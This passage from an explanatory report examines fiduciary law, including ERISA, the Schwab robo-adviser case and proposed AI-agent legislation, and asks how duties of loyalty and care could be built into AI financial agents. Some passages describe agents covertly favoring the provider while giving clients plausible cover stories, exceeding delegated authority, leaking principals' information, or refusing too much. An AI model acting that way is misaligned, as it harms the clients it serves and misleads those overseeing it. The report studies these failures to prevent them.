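| 7% a year | $561,000 | $321,000 |
| 5% a year | $511,000 | $271,000 |
| 3% a year | $464,000 | $224,000 |
| 20% fall in total | $320,000 | $80,000 |
| 45% fall in total | $220,000 | None |

In the fourth row, the client lost $160,000, but she would have lost half of that anyway because the market fell. In the last row, the adviser was just as careless but caused no loss. The choice among the first three rows may matter more than any dispute about what happened. A written investment policy, agreed before anyone knew the result, is good evidence of which portfolio a prudent adviser would have held. If several alternatives are equally plausible, some courts assume the most profitable one, because the fiduciary created the uncertainty.

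Not every court awards missed growth. In *Janes*, where a bank kept too much Kodak stock, New York's highest court limited the award to lost capital, plus interest at the trial judge's discretion. Under that approach, the client would recover $160,000 plus any interest the judge awarded, regardless of what a diversified portfolio would have earned.

A trustee usually cannot use a profit from one breach to offset a loss from another. In *Bartlett*, however, the judge let the bank reduce its liability by the profit on another development, in Guildford, because both projects came from the same policy of speculation.

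Under ERISA, a fiduciary who breaches a duty must personally repay the plan's resulting losses and hand over any profit made by using the plan's assets. A disloyal fiduciary may therefore owe money even in the situation described in the last row of the table. The court can also remove the fiduciary or order changes to the plan.

### Do these cases catch the right people?

Judges and jurors find it hard to ignore hindsight, even when told to. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, most people who did not know whether a flood would occur thought it too unlikely to justify a city's spending on precautions, but most who learned that a flood had occurred considered the decision not to take precautions negligent. Fiduciaries whose investments fail risk being judged the same way. According to PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council Urges Supreme Court to Reject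 ERISA Claims*, the Council, an employers' group, argued in the Intel case that suits based on hindsight are costly and harm savers.

Focusing on process reduces the danger of hindsight because the court can examine documents written before the outcome. It also gives fiduciaries a reason to produce documents for the court. A committee might choose a fund with little analysis and then pay a consultant to write a report supporting the choice. Discovery can expose this if emails contradict the minutes, but it will not catch people who are careful about what they write. Price comparisons are harder to evade. Paperwork could not have justified Edison's plan offering one version of a fund when a materially identical version cost less.

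Lawsuits are also expensive, and in *Cunningham* Justice Samuel Alito predicted that the Court's decision would make the problem worse. Plans need outside firms to keep their records, so almost every plan enters a kind of transaction that is now enough to start a case. Alito expected many employers to settle claims they would win, and he noted an insurer's finding that settlements of suits over excessive fees had risen sixfold since 2016.

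Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defending a case through trial costs $4 million and losing would cost another $30 million. An employer with a 95 percent chance of winning expects to spend $5.5 million if it fights, so settling for $5 million would save it money. If its chance of winning were only 60 percent, it would expect to spend $16 million. Weak claims therefore still settle, though they tend to settle for less than strong ones. The public seldom learns whether a settled claim was weak or strong.

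The Supreme Court suggested that judges could screen cases better by requiring employees to respond with specific facts when a fiduciary invokes an exception, limiting discovery, and making a losing party pay costs. Justice Alito thought the first option was promising but noted that courts seem to use it rarely.

Opponents of the new Labor Department rule argue that lawsuits have pushed plan fees down. Lower fees could also benefit employees whose plans never went to court. In *Cunningham*, the alleged overcharge was between $80 and $165 a year per person, too little for one employee to sue over but a large sum across a whole plan. Group lawsuits are one of the few ways to recover that money.

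A settlement does not establish what prudence required, so it adds no subsidiary rules to the law. Most of the Supreme Court decisions described here concern whether a case may go forward, so they clarify how to sue much more than how to choose a fund. *Tibble* was unusual in reaching a full decision on the funds themselves. The employees won on the remaining issues in 2017, ten years after they sued.

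## Who owes the duty when software makes the decision?

Edison's employees could sue because Edison had a legal duty and the money to pay for breaking it. If an AI agent had put the client's $400,000 into one failing company, she could not sue the agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that software has no legal personality and no assets, and that the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. She would have to sue a firm, and her chances would depend on which firm supplied the agent and what that firm had agreed to do.

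In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a bereaved passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument, calling it "a remarkable submission". The claim was for careless misinformation, not breach of fiduciary duty, but a financial firm that blamed its own software would face the same difficulty.

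### The same agent from different firms

A registered investment adviser who runs a client's AI agent owes the client loyalty and care whether a person or a model picks the investments. Similarly, a trustee who uses a model to manage a trust keeps all the usual duties. Licensing the model from an AI company does not transfer these duties to that company.

A broker's duty to a customer depends on what it does for her. If its software recommends securities, the SEC's separate standard for brokers applies. If the broker only carries out orders she chose herself, it owes her much less.

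Now suppose she subscribes to a general-purpose AI assistant and gives it the password to her brokerage account. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent using shared credentials looks like the user to the other party. The brokerage sees ordinary orders from a customer who makes her own decisions, and the assistant's provider has never agreed to manage her money. She has handed over as much discretion as in the first case, but perhaps nobody owes her a fiduciary duty.

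The provider might still count as an investment adviser, though the law on this point is unsettled. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, with some exceptions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the exception for publishers to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. An assistant that considers the client's age, savings and retirement date is much less like a newsletter. But its provider can argue that it sells a general tool and tells customers not to base investment decisions on it.

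Agents already spend money from real accounts. Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other retailers' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the company does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

### How robo-advisers fitted into adviser law

With a robo-adviser, a client fills in an online questionnaire, and software assigns her a portfolio of funds and rebalances it. This service needed no new statute because the 1940 Act regulates the firm that gives the advice. The firm registers as an adviser and owes the same duties as any other adviser.

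In February 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance on how such a firm can meet those duties when the client may never speak to a person. The firm should explain what its algorithm does, what it assumes and when staff might override it. Its questionnaire should collect enough information to support the advice and deal with contradictory answers. A human adviser would question a client who wants maximum growth but says she cannot accept any loss, whereas software must be programmed to do so. Under the guidance, the firm should also test its code and monitor it in use.

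This approach suits a system with limited inputs. A questionnaire with six questions and four possible answers to each has only 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sets of answers, so a firm could check the portfolio that each set would produce. The firm has the same duty when an agent reads whatever a client types and then decides which trades to place, but complying is much harder because the firm cannot check every possible input.

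### Schwab's cash allocation

The SEC's most important lesson for automated advice came from Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which used a simple algorithm. Charles Schwab launched it in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees. Every portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

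Suppose, using invented figures, that the client's $400,000 account keeps 10 percent, or $40,000, in cash. The bank pays her 0.1 percent on that cash and lends it at 2.5 percent. It earns $960 a year before its costs, the same as a 0.24 percent advisory fee on the whole account, but her statement shows no fee. If an equally safe investment would have paid 2 percent, the arrangement costs her $760 a year.

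According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said Schwab actually based the allocation on how much money it wanted to make.

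Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings, which covered March 2015 to November 2018. NYU SEED, a database of securities enforcement cases, lists $45,907,541 in disgorgement, $5,629,320 in interest and a civil penalty of $135,000,000. The subsidiaries agreed to pay the total of $186,536,861 to harmed clients. They also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and marketing.

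The penalty was about 2.9 times the disgorged profit. By the earlier deterrence formula, such a penalty makes a scheme unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is at least about one in four. This assumes that the disgorged profit was Schwab's whole gain. If Schwab earned more from the cash, the chance would have to be higher.

Clients who sued Schwab themselves were less successful than the SEC. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that six days before the SEC's announcement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by holding too much cash. The SEC's case concerned what Schwab had failed to disclose and did not establish how much cash a prudent adviser would have held.

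In the earlier example of two index funds, anyone could find the conflict by comparing fees. Schwab's conflict was in the allocation itself, and an ordinary portfolio may well hold 10 percent in cash for good reasons. The software could have followed its instructions perfectly and still favored Schwab. Someone inspecting only the trades would probably have missed this, but Schwab's internal analyses contradicted its public explanation.

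A brokerage could do the same to a modern agent with one standing instruction to keep at least a tenth of every account in the brokerage's own cash product. The agent might then tell the client that the cash is for emergencies, which would sound plausible. An auditor would need to see the instruction, how the brokerage chose the figure, and what the brokerage earned from it.

### Regulators after Schwab

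In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed at conflicts of this kind. Advisers and brokers would have had to examine any predictive technology they used with investors, identify conflicts that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, and eliminate those conflicts or neutralize their effect. Disclosing them would not have been enough. The rule might have required Schwab to set the cash allocation without regard to its bank's income.

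The proposal defined technology so broadly that critics said it would cover spreadsheets and simple calculators. They also objected that it abandoned disclosure and consent, the usual way of handling advisers' conflicts. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other unfinished proposals, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Advisers' existing duties remain, so an adviser still cannot hide a conflict inside a model, but no special rule requires advisers to search their models for conflicts or remove any they find.

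Regulators have since mostly applied existing rules to AI. The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 include whether automated tools give advice that fits clients' profiles and whether firms describe those tools accurately. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, warned in its December 2025 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended to give and take many steps that are hard to trace afterward. It also warned that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

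Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. The FCA mainly supervises financial firms, so its statements are little help to a client who has connected a general-purpose assistant to her account.

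### What the consumer terms offer

Her contract with the assistant's provider does not help much either. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 19, 2026. None of the four providers accepted duties of loyalty or care, and all placed the risk of relying on the system largely on the user, through warnings about accuracy, disclaimers of professional advice and limits on liability. This was also true for paid versions.

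Anthropic's terms make users responsible for Claude's actions as well as for what they type. They also prohibit relying on the service to buy or sell securities, because Anthropic is neither a broker nor a registered adviser. OpenAI's terms put the use of outputs at the user's "sole risk". Google tells users not to rely on its services for financial advice, and xAI prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's legal or material rights.

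The liability limits are low compared with retirement savings. Anthropic's is the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. If the client pays $20 a month, the limit is $120, even if an error costs her $160,000. Google's is the greater of $200 and a year's fees, or $240 at the same price. Consumer law may override such limits in some cases, but she would have to go to court to find out whether it does in hers.

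Greenwood found no clause in the four consumer documents that expressly denies a fiduciary relationship. OpenAI and xAI do deny an agency relationship in their business terms. The silence in the consumer terms leaves a little room to argue that a provider took on a duty through its conduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues think such an argument would probably fail, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly.

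The survey covers four companies that supply general assistants. A brokerage or start-up that builds a financial agent on one of their models has its own contract with the client. If the firm is a registered adviser, that contract cannot waive the firm's fiduciary duty altogether.

### Undoing a mistaken transaction

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. Section 10 gives individuals a limited right to cancel, which they cannot sign away. It applies if an individual makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. To cancel, she must promptly report the error, return what she received and not have benefited from it.

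Suppose the client means to order 10 lamps from a retailer's website but types 100, and the site charges her card without showing a confirmation page. She can cancel if she acts quickly. The retailer could have prevented the dispute by including that page.

The outcome is less clear if her own AI agent orders the 100 lamps. Greenwood, who cites the provision as section 10(b), thinks a user may be able to cancel when her agent completes a transaction without giving her a chance to confirm it. But the uniform text refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. A court could decide that she made no error, or that the retailer's site offered a confirmation page and her agent clicked through it. In either case she might have to pay and then try to recover the money from her agent's provider.

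The right is also poorly suited to investments. The Act excludes transactions to the extent that the main commercial code's rules on securities govern them. If a client could cancel a mistaken share purchase if the price fell but keep it if the price rose, the seller would bear the losses from her agent's mistakes. It is safer for the agent to ask the client before placing an unusually large order.

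### Accepting the duties by contract

Greenwood proposes that a company that builds an agent promise specific conduct in its terms, such as disclosing commissions, staying within a spending limit and asking before a major purchase. The company could do this without waiting for courts or Congress, and even if the maker of the underlying model promised nothing. The promises would be definite enough to enforce as contract terms and to check with the test suite that Greenwood built.

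Companies that sell software to law firms already often accept a similar duty by agreeing to act as the firm's confidential agent. Their customers need the protection recognized in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court held that a client's confidential communications with a lawyer can stay protected when they pass through an accountant who is helping the lawyer. Greenwood infers that consumer AI companies avoid such duties by commercial choice.

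The comparison may be too hopeful for retail finance. A law firm knows what it needs and can refuse to buy a product that lacks it, but most retail clients will not compare contracts. A promise to avoid specific conflicts also doesn't cover conflicts missing from the list. If Schwab had promised only to disclose commissions, its cash allocation might have complied. A claim for breach of contract also would not normally lead to disgorgement.

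### Making providers fiduciaries by statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers, starting with fields such as finance and health care. The duty would apply only when an agent under the firm's control acts for a user under delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. They model this limit on ERISA, which makes someone a fiduciary only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

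Firms would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users toward their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for other purposes. In sensitive fields such as finance, the agent would need the user's approval before taking certain actions. The approval requirement needs a sensible threshold, since a client who must approve 300 small rebalancing trades a year will soon approve them without reading them.

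Naming both developers and deployers prevents each from blaming the other, but it leaves open who must pay. If a brokerage secretly tells a licensed model to prefer its own funds, the model's developer may have no way to know. If the developer trained the model to favor a business partner, the brokerage may be just as unaware. Lange suggests that the duty should follow control over the relevant choice, which would resolve both cases as long as records show who made it.

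Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a narrower bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on June 29 and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would let people use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms. According to a summary from Warner's office (2026), an agent with such access would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

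Under the June draft, the agent must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. It may not act against her directions or reasonable expectations, or benefit itself at her expense. It may not pass its authority to another company's system without her specific permission. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

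The draft's wording would cause problems in finance. It prohibits managing a financial account in a way that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". A fall in the stock market is foreseeable, so a literal reading could prevent an agent from buying any shares. Courts would presumably read the clause together with the duty of prudence, but the draft would be better if it said so. The draft also forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. Schwab's cash allocation benefited its bank, not its software, so a revised version should name the provider and its affiliates.

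The draft's coverage is another problem. It defines these agents by their authority to deal with a platform that has more than 50 million US customers, so an agent that trades only through a smaller brokerage would apparently not be covered. The draft is also stricter than adviser law in one respect, because users cannot waive or limit the duties by any form of consent. This protects users from signing away the duties in forty pages of terms, but it might prevent a well-informed client from accepting a conflict she considers harmless.

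Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when it exceeds its authority. Riedl and Desai identified this kind of gap in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), arguing that computer science has studied how an agent should interpret incomplete instructions but has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with the agent. Agency law addresses all three. If the client's agent sells her house fund by mistake, the buyer also needs to know whether the sale stands.

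### Objections to widening fiduciary status

The proposals revive an older debate. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain argued that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company whose profits depend on exploiting users' data cannot be loyal to those users the way a doctor is to a patient. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, who benefit from that exploitation. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty would make the companies look trustworthy and replace stronger measures, such as limits on their business models or market power.

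Balkin answered the point about shareholders by saying that directors must pursue profit within the law, which would include a duty to users. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that finance and health care companies already manage both sets of duties. This seems right for an adviser paid by its clients, but it is less convincing for an agent that is free to use and whose provider is paid by the sellers the agent recommends. Loyalty to users might leave that provider with no way to fund the service. Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like those in Warner's bill to push companies toward subscriptions or flat fees. The bill also partly addresses the fear about stronger measures, since it combines the duties with a right to choose a competing agent.

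Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could yet enforce such duties well. Agents cannot reliably explain why they acted, so a reasonable but mistaken guess about what a user wants may look the same as favoritism toward the provider. Goodman also worries about relying on the FTC after the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies. But Goodman thinks Congress could advance the science of auditing, and a legal demand for proof may be one way to do it.

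Private lawsuits would not make up for weak regulators. Like excessive plan fees, a biased agent may cost each user too little to justify a lawsuit, and few would notice the loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want providers to report unauthorized actions and financial damage to the FTC. Such reports would reveal an agent that emptied an account, but would be less likely to reveal one that always chose a slightly worse fund, unless someone had tested for that bias.

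## How could fiduciary duties be written into an AI agent's objective?

A firm may owe a client loyalty and care by law or by contract. In either case, an agent's behavior comes from its training, its instructions and the code around it, so someone has to decide how to build the two duties into each of these.

### From a duty to a design in six steps

Benthall and Shekman propose six steps: context, identification, assessment, aggregation, loyalty and care. Each step is a set of questions for a designer or an auditor, and the early answers determine what the later questions mean. Benthall and Shekman warn that following the steps can never guarantee compliance, because the law is unsettled and a court judges the facts afterward.

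The designer starts by defining the context in which the agent will act, including its purpose, roles and norms. For the client, the context is retirement investing by a US retail investor, and adviser law supplies most of the norms. If the same software also paid her electricity bills, the designer would need to define a second context, because prudence in paying bills means paying on time and doesn't involve diversification.

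Identification means deciding who the principals are. The client is a principal, but the brokerage's technicians are not, even though they also operate the software. The agent may simply obey the technicians on technical matters, but it owes the client more than obedience. Because the client's instructions are incomplete and the system's design can influence them, Benthall and Shekman favor a "best-interests" model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary uses discretion for the principal's benefit. An email provider follows this model when it keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

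Assessing the client's interests is the hardest step. An agent could infer them from her past behavior, ask her to compare outcomes or measure her well-being, but different preferences can explain the same behavior. If she sold all her shares in the last crash, she may have panicked, needed cash for a new roof or been unable to bear the loss, and each explanation calls for a different portfolio today. Benthall and Shekman suggest that the law can sometimes define the client's interests for the agent. They read the prudent investor rule as reducing a trustee's task to maximizing risk-adjusted returns. But the rule does not fully define those interests, because the agent still has to find out how much risk suits the client.

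If the client shares the account with her husband, the agent must also combine their interests. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has shown that no method has every desirable property. The agent can avoid some of this difficulty by using a partial ranking: it discards any portfolio that is worse for both spouses than some available alternative, and lets the couple choose among the rest. Under the duty of impartiality, the agent may not favor whichever spouse brings the brokerage more business.

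Loyalty has two parts, a general rule against designing the system in conflict with the principals' interests and specific rules for the context. The brokerage would first keep its own revenue out of the agent's objective, then add rules on matters such as confidentiality and disclosure. According to Lange, a firm must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralize it if it cannot, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Good returns would not excuse a brokerage that had trained its agent to pursue sales revenue, either in Lange's view or under the strict rule for trustees.

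The duty of care requires an agent to have good information before it acts. Benthall and Shekman single out inductive bias, the assumptions that dominate a model's output when it has little data. The client's one sentence contains almost no information about how much loss she can bear, so the agent's default assumptions will largely determine her portfolio. Defaults learned from the posts of young day traders would suit few 55-year-olds, so a careful designer chooses them deliberately.

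*Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) translates loyalty into the alignment of an AI system's goals and values, and care into robustness, or reliable performance. Robustness leaves out part of the duty of care, because an agent could perform very reliably without ever asking a client about her debts. Boine's distinction between disloyal companies and disloyal systems is more useful, because the two need different remedies. One brokerage may succeed in training an agent to pursue the brokerage's profit, while another may try to train a loyal agent and fail.

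### Limits, standards and cases

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three ways to do this: the content of law can specify what a system should do, methods of legal interpretation can guide it when its instructions are unclear, and legal concepts can serve as a blueprint for its relationship with people. These concepts include fiduciary loyalty and an agent's duty, in some cases, to ask for clarification. They regard law as a minimum standard that other alignment methods should supplement. This seems right for finance, where an agent could obey the law and still give mediocre advice.

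A designer can put fiduciary requirements into code, written instructions or training. Code can block orders above a certain size, restrict the agent to approved products or cap its monthly spending. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), Lo and Ross include "compliance modules" in their research agenda for financial advice, alongside normative frameworks and rules designed jointly with regulators. Checks on orders would fit naturally in such a module.

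A limit in code holds even if the model loses its instructions, as OpenClaw did. But it has the same kinds of gaps as any other rule, like the 10 percent cap that ten similar banks satisfied. If the brokerage draws up the list of approved products, the list may also reflect the brokerage's conflict of interest. Writing a legal rule as code also takes judgment. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

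Nay proposes putting the fiduciary standard in the instruction instead, using an imaginary AI adviser as an example. The first version maximizes a client's expected wealth at retirement and takes enormous risks. The second maximizes her chance of a comfortable minimum, but fills her account with assets she cannot sell for close to their stated value. The third version's instruction adds the words "serve as a fiduciary to me", which refer it to a large body of case law.

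Nay thinks this reverses the usual pattern, in which a standard is easy to write but hard to follow. For a model, most of the work happens in training, after which it can easily apply the standard to situations nobody listed. However, the added words help only if the model has learned what they mean and follows them, and an auditor cannot tell from the instruction whether it does.

Training on cases can teach distinctions that are hard to state as a rule, such as when a trustee should keep a family's favorite stock. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this method with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Caputo likens training on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, and training on cases to Cass Sunstein's account of judges reasoning by analogy.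 Caputo argues that alignment needs a more sophisticated combination of rules and cases.

Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because most disputes settle and ordinary good advice seldom reaches a judge. A model trained only on judgments might learn what provokes lawsuits better than what serves clients. It seems sensible to give the client's agent hard limits on the few actions that could ruin her and a broad standard for everything else, and to use cases to teach and test that standard.

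### An illustrative objective

The following formalization is an original illustration, not a published proposal. Let *a* be a plan for the client's money and θ everything relevant that the agent does not know about her, including her preferences, pension and health. U(a, θ) measures how good the plan is for her. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes

E[U(a, θ) | what the agent knows]

subject to four constraints:

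- (a) The plan includes only actions she has authorized.
- (b) The choice would be the same if the provider's payoff changed and everything that affects her stayed the same.
- (c) No more than 10 percent of her savings goes into one company, unless the agent first records a specific reason.
- (d) The agent asks her a question whenever the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking.

Her instruction is still "grow my savings as much as you can". The agent that maximized her expected balance put all $400,000 into a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by 25. Replacing her balance with her utility removes most of that bet before any constraint applies. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her and losing everything is infinitely bad. If the agent divides her money between the start-up and the fund that returns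 7 percent a year, the best share *f* for the start-up maximizes

0.1 × ln(1.967(1 − f) + 25f) + 0.9 × ln(1.967(1 − f))

The answer is about 2.3 percent, or $9,000.

The agent's estimates may still be wrong. If it chooses only between one stock and a safe investment, an agent maximizing logarithmic utility invests a share of roughly (μ − r)/σ² in the stock, where μ is the stock's expected return, r the safe return and σ the stock's volatility. With a safe return of 4 percent, a volatility of 40 percent and an expected return of 8 percent, it puts a quarter of her money into the stock. If it mistakenly expects 20 percent, it puts in all of her money. If it expects 30 percent, it buys $650,000 of the stock, $250,000 of it with borrowed money.

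Constraint (a) removes the loan because she never authorized borrowing. Constraint (c) then cuts the holding to $40,000. This limit exists to protect her from overconfident forecasts, so a high forecast could not justify an exception, though a large tax bill on shares she already owns could.

Constraint (b) covers the choice between the index fund that charges 0.05 percent and the brokerage's own, which charges 0.65 percent. Utility alone would favor the cheaper fund, unless training or instructions had biased the agent toward the brokerage's product. A tester can check for this bias by keeping the 0.65 percent fee but paying it to an unrelated party. If the agent then stops choosing the fund, the brokerage's income was affecting its choice. The agent may still choose the brokerage's fund if its fee falls to 0.03 percent, because the client gains from the lower price.

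The provider's payoff must include more than fund fees. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) lists order routing, securities lending and revenue sharing with affiliates as other sources of bias that users may not see. The constraint must also cover the people who write the agent's instructions. An agent told to keep 10 percent of every account in the brokerage's cash product would do so regardless of what the brokerage earned, so it would pass a test of the agent alone. The test should be whether the brokerage would have chosen 10 percent if it had earned nothing from the cash.

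For constraint (d), suppose the agent is choosing between two portfolios without knowing whether she has a pension. The invented figures below are the guaranteed balances after ten years that she would consider as good as each portfolio.

| Portfolio | If she has a pension | If she has none |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | $700,000 | $430,000 |
| Cautious | $640,000 | $620,000 |

If both possibilities are equally likely, the bold portfolio averages $565,000 and the cautious one $630,000, so an agent that doesn't ask would choose the cautious one. If it asks, it can choose the better portfolio in either case, for an average of $660,000, so asking is worth $30,000. Even if the agent is 99 percent sure that she has a pension, asking is worth $1,900, far more than a minute of her time. For a routine trade with a 1 percent chance of a $50 mistake, asking is worth at most 50 cents, so the agent should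 make the trade without asking.

This objective has three weaknesses. An agent that is wrongly certain about the pension will assign no value to asking about it, so the firm should make some questions compulsory, much as the SEC expects advisers to ask about a client's finances. Comparing outcomes under different possible preferences requires a common scale, and guaranteed balances are only one possible scale. Nobody can read a language model's code to confirm that it meets constraint (b), because the model has no labeled variable for the provider's payoff.

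### Do models know what a fiduciary owes?

The broad standard depends on how well a model understands fiduciary law, which Nay tested in January 2023. A legal data company supplied more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay selected the 1,000 that discussed the subject most and used an OpenAI model to break each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of that action. After filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

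Models then read the situation and the action and predicted whether the court's view was positive or negative, or answered "unsure". Always predicting the same view would have scored about 50 percent. A small OpenAI model from 2020 scored 27 percent, and two later models scored 73 and 78 percent. Nay concluded that models' understanding of legal standards would probably keep improving as the models did.

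The test has two weaknesses. The model that scored 78 percent had also produced the labels, and paralegals had not yet finished checking them. Some labels may also record accusations rather than findings. In a published example about M&T Bank's retirement plan, three of the six steps describe what "plaintiffs allege", but the labels present the court as viewing the bank's actions negatively. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss would only have assumed the allegations were true.

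*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how models behave when they act for someone. It turns five duties from agency law into checks that software can run on the record of a negotiation. In 1,764 scenarios, an agent bargains for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and sales. The agent may accept good offers on its own but must ask the principal before accepting offers in a middle band. It succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome with no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

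Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of scenarios, and 48 percent of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty. Most ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. A simple rule-based program, written with knowledge of how the scenarios were generated, succeeded in 92 percent. Fixed rules can therefore work well when the task is narrow and the duties are precise, but they were harder to add to a language model. Liu tried this on one model, and neither prompting nor a guard in code raised its success rate substantially.

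### Training an agent to protect its principal

In *Loyal Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *AM-Bench*, tried to train loyalty directly. They define loyalty as control of information. A loyal agent must not reveal facts that an outsider could exploit or let an outsider's misleading claims change its decisions. They used 10,298 artificial examples in six areas, including bargaining and financial advice, with 8,161 for training and 1,041 for the final test.

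In the exercises on leaks, the model in training writes several replies to the other side. A second model, which has not seen the principal's private information, reads each reply and tries to reconstruct it. A third model scores the leakage L, giving more weight to more sensitive facts, and the reply's usefulness U. The reward is

R = U − 0.5L

A fully useful reply that leaks 60 percent of the weighted private information earns 0.7, while an equally useful reply that leaks nothing earns 1. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. In the exercises on manipulation, the model earns the most if it reaches the decision that the reliable evidence supports and cites that evidence. It earns less if the decision is right but the reasons are wrong, and loses points if the decision is wrong.

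The table gives test results for three small open models and two commercial models that their makers have since replaced. The "prompted" columns show the effect of instructions to reason about loyalty.

| Model | Leakage, as released | Leakage, prompted | Leakage, trained | Correct decisions, as released | Correct decisions, prompted | Correct decisions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 54% | 19% | 54% | 73% | 66% |
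| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 19% | 6% | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 57% | 13% | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 16% | – | 84% | 83% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 12% | – | 88% | 87% | – |

Training cut leakage much more than prompting did and raised usefulness by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Most of the improvement persisted when a different model played the outsider. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 percent of replies, at similar rates before and after training, so the trained models did not improve by lying more. When they still leaked, it was often because they added a supporting fact that nobody had requested. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics or stories instead did not consistently make it more loyal.

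An earlier study, Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), found that prompting, imitation of a well-prompted model and training on a single reward all traded one failure for another, so agents either leaked information or refused too much. On that study's benchmark, the new training cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful failures from 41.7 to 12.0 percent, while a larger model trained by imitation had a rate of 30.6 percent. This reduction and the gain in usefulness suggest that better training can ease the trade-off, though the two studies measure usefulness and refusal differently.

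The main limitation for the client is how *Loyal Agents* defines loyalty. In its exercises, the threat always comes from an outsider, such as a landlord or a pushy seller. But the client's brokerage is on her side of the conversation, and it wrote the agent's instructions. An agent could keep every secret, resist every false endorsement and still put her money into the brokerage's expensive fund. A similar method could address this by varying what the brokerage earns during training and penalizing the agent if its recommendation changes, but *Loyal Agents* does not test that.

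### What she says, what she wants and what she needs

All these methods need a definition of the client's interests, which could mean what she asks for, what she would want on reflection or what she needs. Suppose she asks to withdraw $40,000 for a trip around the world. At 7 percent a year, the money would grow to about $79,000 by the time she retires. An agent that simply follows her requests would send her the $40,000, while one concerned only with her needs might refuse.

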